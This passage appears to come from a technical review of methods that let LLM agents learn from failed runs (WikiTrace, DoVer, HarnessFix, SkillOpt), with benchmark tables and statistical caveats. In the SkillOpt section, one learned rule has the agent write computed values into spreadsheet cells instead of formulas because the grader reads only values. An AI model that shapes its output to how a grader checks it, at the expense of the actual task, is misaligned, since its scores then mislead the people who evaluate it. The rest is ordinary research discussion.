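The researchers tested WikiTrace with DeepSeek-V4-Flash on eight sets of tasks from AlfWorld, ScienceWorld, AppWorld, PlanCraft (crafting in Minecraft) and the retail part of τ³-bench (customer service). The most useful comparison is with an agent that had the same lessons but not the source files or the instructions to open them.

They measured helped and harmed tasks separately, because an average can hide harm. Let *B* be the usual result on a task without memory, meaning the majority of three runs, and *M* the result of a run with memory, with 1 for success and 0 for failure. Then

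Gain = P(*M* = 1 | *B* = 0)

Regression = P(*M* = 0 | *B* = 1)

Gain is the success rate on tasks the agent usually fails without memory, and Regression is the failure rate on tasks it usually solves without memory. The researchers also ran the agent three more times without memory to see how often results change by chance. The table's third column shows the increase in Gain over those reruns, in percentage points.

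| Version | Average score | Gain above a plain rerun | Regression |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No memory | 79.5 | 0 | 9.7% |
| Lessons alone | 87.0 | 27 | 6.5% |
| WikiTrace | 90.2 | 35 | 4.5% |

WikiTrace had the highest score on all eight sets. Its average lead of 3.2 points over lessons alone is less certain, because the two averages have standard deviations of 1.6 and 2.5 points over three trials and half of the lead comes from the two crafting sets. When the researchers repeated the test on three of the sets with another model, GLM-5.3-Flash, the lead was 1.8 points.

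The first row shows that without any memory, the agent failed 9.7% of the tasks it usually solves. An experimenter who counts every such failure as harm from a lesson will therefore blame lessons for some failures that happened by chance. Compared with this baseline, even the lessons without links did more good than harm on tasks the agent could already solve, because Regression fell from 9.7% to 6.5%.

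Lessons drawn only from failed runs were riskier than lessons drawn from both failed and successful runs. Without links to the evidence, their Regression was 9.3% on the crafting tasks and 9.4% in ScienceWorld, compared with about 5% and 8% for the mixed set. With links, the rates fell to 7.1% and 8.9%, which removed only part of the difference. The improvement in ScienceWorld was less than one task per trial. Plain reruns averaged 9.7% over all eight sets, so even without links, lessons from failures may be no worse than having no memory at all.

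Agents opened a source more often on harder tasks. In the three text-based environments, they did so in 22% of runs on tasks the agent always solved without memory and 44% on tasks it never solved. Most often, they were routinely checking how a similar run had gone, and in those runs they did only 3.4 points better than with lessons alone. The lead was 10.4 points when the agent opened a source after a problem, such as a failed action or a doubt about a lesson. It was largest, at 17.3 points, when the agent was blocked and looked for one specific fact.

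These figures don't measure how much the reading itself helped, because the agent chose when to read. Runs in which it opened no source also beat lessons alone, by 0.6 to 12.4 points depending on the tasks. In those runs, the agent reported using 19% to 28% fewer lessons. The warning about unreliable guesses may have made it more selective, and could account for part of WikiTrace's advantage. Testing a version with the warning but no source files would separate the effect of the warning from that of reading.

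A model judge provided more direct evidence that the links reduced the harm from bad lessons. It reviewed failures on tasks that the agent had solved in all three runs without memory. It attributed 26 failures to a lesson that was wrong or didn't apply when the agent used lessons alone, and 13 when it used WikiTrace. WikiTrace cost only 1.17 times as much per task as lessons alone.

The design puts every lesson in the first prompt, which limits how many lessons it can handle in practice. An agent with thousands of lessons would have to search for the relevant ones, and might never see two contradictory lessons together.

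### Testing a cause by changing it

If a reflection blames a particular step, the most direct test is to go back to that step, correct it and let the agent continue. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DoVer*, built a system that does this for teams of agents. It treats each diagnosis as a hypothesis and works in four stages:

1. A model divides the record wherever the agents made a new plan, because each plan can fail for its own reason.
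2. For each part, it names a suspected step and explains what went wrong there.
3. It rewrites the plan or instruction at that step.
4. The system restores the saved state from just before the step and runs the agents onward three times with the new text.

A diagnosis counts as validated if at least two of the three reruns succeed. It counts as refuted if the agents follow the new instruction in at least two reruns but make little or no extra progress. If they make more progress without succeeding, it is partially validated. Any other result is inconclusive, usually because the agents couldn't or didn't follow the new instruction.

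The system tested 234 diagnoses on three sets of web-search tasks. It validated 49, partially validated 16 and refuted 46. The other 123 were inconclusive. The agents ran on GPT-4o, an old model, and a current one would probably follow the new instructions more often.

One of the refuted diagnoses was that the browsing agent had failed to find a data file. The system told the agent to open the file, and it did, but the team still failed. According to the original record, the agent had already opened that file. The second step of the check would have caught this factual error in the diagnosis without a rerun.

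In one inconclusive case, the correction was to jump to the bottom of a web page, which had a link to a paper. The browsing agent had no command for that, so it scrolled down one screen instead. The failed rerun was therefore no evidence against the diagnosis. After the researchers added a command for scrolling to the bottom and improved the handling of PDF files, the system solved this task and two other inconclusive ones.

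Even a validated diagnosis may be incomplete. Several different corrections can rescue the same run, so success after one of them doesn't show that the step it changed was the only cause of the failure. The reruns may also succeed by luck. If an agent would succeed in 30% of reruns with nothing changed, it has about a 22% chance of succeeding at least twice in three. Restarting from the same point without the correction would measure that baseline rate, but the validation rule doesn't require it.

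### Following the evidence through the software

Some failures come from the harness, the software around the model, which includes its tools, prompts and stopping rules. An agent that reflects only on its own decisions will tend to miss these causes. *From Failed Trajectories to Reliable LLM Agents* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents HarnessFix, which diagnoses harness faults from records of failed runs and then repairs them.

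In one AppWorld task, the agent had to request a payment. It read the instructions for the payment tool, which listed the recipient's email address as a required field, and then sent a request without the address. The request failed, but the harness caught the error and recorded the step as a success. Because of that record, a rule meant to stop the agent from finishing too early let it end the task, even though no payment request existed.

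A reflection that relied on the recorded status would have placed the fault somewhere after the request. To prevent this, HarnessFix adds three kinds of links to the record. The first connects a piece of information to the later steps that used it or should have used it, which exposes the missing address. The second shows why the harness moved from one step to the next. The third points to the code or prompt responsible. The repair for this case was to accept a task as complete only if the expected change, here a new payment request, had occurred.

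Three annotators labeled 80 failed runs to measure the effect of the links. The table shows the percentage of diagnoses that matched their labels, with GPT-5 mini as the model.

| What the model reads | Right step | Right cause |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The raw record | 55.0 | 53.8 |
| Plus links between pieces of information | 70.0 | 68.8 |
| Plus reasons for each next step | 77.5 | 75.0 |
| Plus links to code and prompts | 85.0 | 83.8 |

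This large improvement suggests that a model often misreads a record because the relevant facts are far apart in it. But the labels also come from people reading records, so an 85% match with them doesn't mean that a rerun would confirm 85% of the diagnoses.

HarnessFix groups diagnoses from several tasks that point to the same fault before it changes anything, since one failure may be an accident. An agent that stores lessons could do the same before it turns a diagnosis into a general rule, although diagnoses can also agree because the same model repeated a mistake.

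### Model judges and gaps in the record

Most of these systems use a model as a judge at some point, and such judges are more reliable for some claims than for others. The WikiTrace researchers required their judges to support every label with a word-for-word quotation from the agent's record. A program searched the record for each quotation and sent the answer back if the quotation was missing. This kind of search largely settles whether an event is in the record, as does extracting failed actions by program, the method Dixit and colleagues used.

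The record doesn't settle what an event means. Two judges agreed fairly well on why the agent had opened a source (κ of 0.77), less well on what it was looking for (0.63), and only moderately on the causal question of how the source affected its next actions (0.46). For the causal question, the researchers took the majority of three judges, but 46 of 508 cases had no majority.

People also have difficulty identifying the decisive mistake in a failed run. Ma, Zhang and colleagues reviewed 29 failed runs from a well-known benchmark for this task and considered the human label doubtful in 14 of them. GPT-5 matched the label in 53% of the clear cases and 7% of the doubtful ones. A judge is therefore not always wrong when it disagrees with a human label.

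SAGE's skeptical critic and Wang's separate curator help in another way, because neither is reviewing its own work. But they read the same record as the agent that failed, so they can't recover information missing from that record.

Records are often incomplete. Ma, Zhang and colleagues couldn't reuse published logs of failed runs because the logs contained only the agents' messages. Restarting a run partway through also requires the saved state of the browser and other tools. Chen, Wang and colleagues studied the development history of 30 open-source agents and found that poor logging was among the three most common kinds of fault in the harness. When a record is incomplete, the lack of an error message is weak evidence that no error occurred, as the payment request shows.

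A usable record of an experiment has to contain the settings the program actually used, the random seed, the code and data versions, and the full error output. Du recommends keeping raw records in a separate store alongside any summaries. In the learning-rate example, one logged line showing the rate in use would have made the false diagnosis easy to reject.

### Accepting a lesson only if it helps

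A system can test whether a lesson improves results without determining what caused the failure. *SkillOpt* (Yang, Gong and colleagues, 2026) does this for a single document of instructions that the agent reads before every task. It divides the tasks into three groups: one for producing lessons, one for deciding which to keep, and one for the final test.

The agent attempts a batch of tasks from the first group. An optimizer model uses the agent's successes and failures to propose additions, deletions and replacements to the document, normally at most four at a time. The agent then attempts the second group of tasks with the revised document, and the system keeps the revision only if the score is strictly higher than before. Within each pass through the training tasks, the system also gives the optimizer the failed revisions and how much they lowered the score, which helps it avoid proposing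 them again.

With GPT-5.5, the average score on six benchmarks rose from 58.8 without instructions to 82.3 with the document. On spreadsheet tasks, it rose from 41.8 to 80.7. One learned rule for these tasks was to write computed values into the cells instead of formulas, because the grader read only the values. These scores come from the third group of tasks, which played no part in choosing the revisions, so they are good evidence that the document helped on new tasks from the same benchmarks.

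The system accepted only one to four revisions per benchmark. Chance would also produce a small number, so this is very weak evidence that the acceptance test has a real effect, although Yang and colleagues regard it as direct evidence. Suppose ten revisions have no effect, and every score varies randomly around the same average. The first revision has a one-in-two chance of beating the original score, the second has a one-in-three chance of beating both earlier scores, and so on. The expected number of acceptances is 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/11, or about two. The large gains on the final test do show that the accepted revisions weren't useless.

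The ablations in *SkillOpt* remove other parts of the system but keep the acceptance test, so they don't isolate its effect. HarnessFix compares results with and without an acceptance test. Its test accepts a repair only if, on separate validation tasks, the repair reduces the target fault and doesn't break too many tasks that the agent could already solve. The table shows the percentage of test tasks completed with GPT-5 mini. GAIA questions require web research and work with files.

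| Benchmark | Original harness | Without diagnosis from the record | Without the acceptance test | Full HarnessFix |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GAIA | 43.3 | 51.1 | 55.6 | 61.7 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | 45.3 | 50.7 | 53.3 | 57.3 |
| AppWorld | 36.7 | 38.1 | 39.3 | 43.0 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 17.6 | 21.6 | 24.5 | 26.5 |

Scores were 2 to 6 points lower without the acceptance test and 5 to 11 points lower without the diagnosis. An acceptance test can reject a bad repair but can't produce a good one. Each difference is uncertain because the test sets are small. Terminal-Bench had 34 test tasks, so its 2-point difference is less than one task.

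The limit on broken tasks is a good addition, since a revision can raise the average while breaking a few tasks the agent used to solve. But the limit has to allow for chance. In the WikiTrace experiment, the agent failed 9.7% of its usually solved tasks on a plain rerun. At that rate, about three of 30 such tasks will seem to break under a revision that has no effect.

Noise also affects the decision to accept a revision. For AlfWorld, Yang and colleagues used 140 tasks to choose revisions. At a 90% success rate, the standard error is about 2.5 points, so a revision that scores one point higher may be no better. *Beyond Endpoint Performance* (2026) describes a version of SkillOpt that tests the old and new documents on the same cases each time. This removes differences in task difficulty, but chance still affects each run.

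Judging many revisions on the same tasks makes the winning score too high, because each revision is another chance to fit those particular tasks. Hu and Tang found this with small selection sets. The third group of tasks keeps this bias out of the final estimate, but only as long as nobody uses it to choose between versions. Even then, the system can still accept revisions that fit only the second group.

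In the experiments by Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, where agents learned only from failures, SkillOpt's scores on new tasks fluctuated less than those of the two methods without an acceptance test. The researchers think the test may be the reason. The gains on new tasks were still small, so the test seems to have kept out some harmful lessons without supplying useful ones. It also doesn't check whether a lesson's explanation is true. In the learning-rate example, a revision that happened to fix the name of the setting would pass even if it also included advice to use low rates.

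### Comparing a lesson with other text

If an agent does better with a lesson, the improvement may not come from the lesson's content. Control conditions can rule out other explanations.

| Compare the lesson with | A better result with the lesson rules out | What remains possible |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No lesson, with the same number of attempts | That another attempt was enough | Any added text would have helped |
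| Irrelevant text of the same length | That any added text would have helped | General advice would have done as well |
| A lesson from another task | That general advice would have done as well | The lesson helps, but its explanation is false |

The first comparison is easy to set up. *Beyond Endpoint Performance* removes the document of instructions from the prompt during a test and leaves the saved copy unchanged, so the same agent can run with and without it. Both versions need the same tasks and number of attempts, and neither should keep learning during the test.

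Zhao, Wang and colleagues give examples of the second kind of control. One irrelevant "lesson" is that literature contains various genres and styles, and their filler text consists of dots, asterisks and dollar signs. They introduce both to the agent as experience from a similar task, just as they introduce real lessons. The introduction itself might make an agent more careful, so using it in every version keeps the comparison fair.

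A shuffled control can mean two different things. Zhao, Wang and colleagues randomly reorder the steps in the record of a relevant run. If the agent does as well as with the original order, it is probably using facts or command names from the record rather than the order of the steps. Qin and colleagues shuffle whole lessons between projects, which tests whether a lesson has to match the task.

If the real lesson does no better than its control, the lesson may be false, or the agent may have already known it or ignored it. Zhao, Wang and colleagues found that agents relied strongly on raw records and much less consistently on condensed lessons. An experimenter should therefore check whether the agent's actions ever followed a lesson before rejecting it for having no effect. The case for a lesson is stronger if the improvement occurs only where the lesson applies. The corrected lesson about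 learning rates, for example, should be tested both on projects where the code ignores a setting and on projects where the settings work. In the second group, it should do nothing except add one printed line.

These comparisons require many runs. For an agent that succeeds about half the time, detecting a gain of 10 percentage points takes roughly 400 attempts per condition, by the rule Bjarnason and colleagues used for coding agents. Testing one lesson against three controls therefore takes about 1,600 attempts. Testing several lessons together takes fewer attempts, but a harmful lesson can then go unnoticed if a useful one offsets it. Restarting from the point where the lesson applies also reduces the number of full runs, because the agent doesn't have to repeat the earlier steps.

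Running 1,600 attempts is possible for short web tasks, though it takes a lot of compute. SkillOpt used between 21 million and 214 million tokens to produce each document of instructions. For research projects like those at Amazon, where a single experiment can take many hours, even a second run may be impractical. An agent on such a project can rarely measure what one lesson contributes, but it can still look up the evidence, list the rival causes and run a small test, such as one pass at a learning rate of zero.
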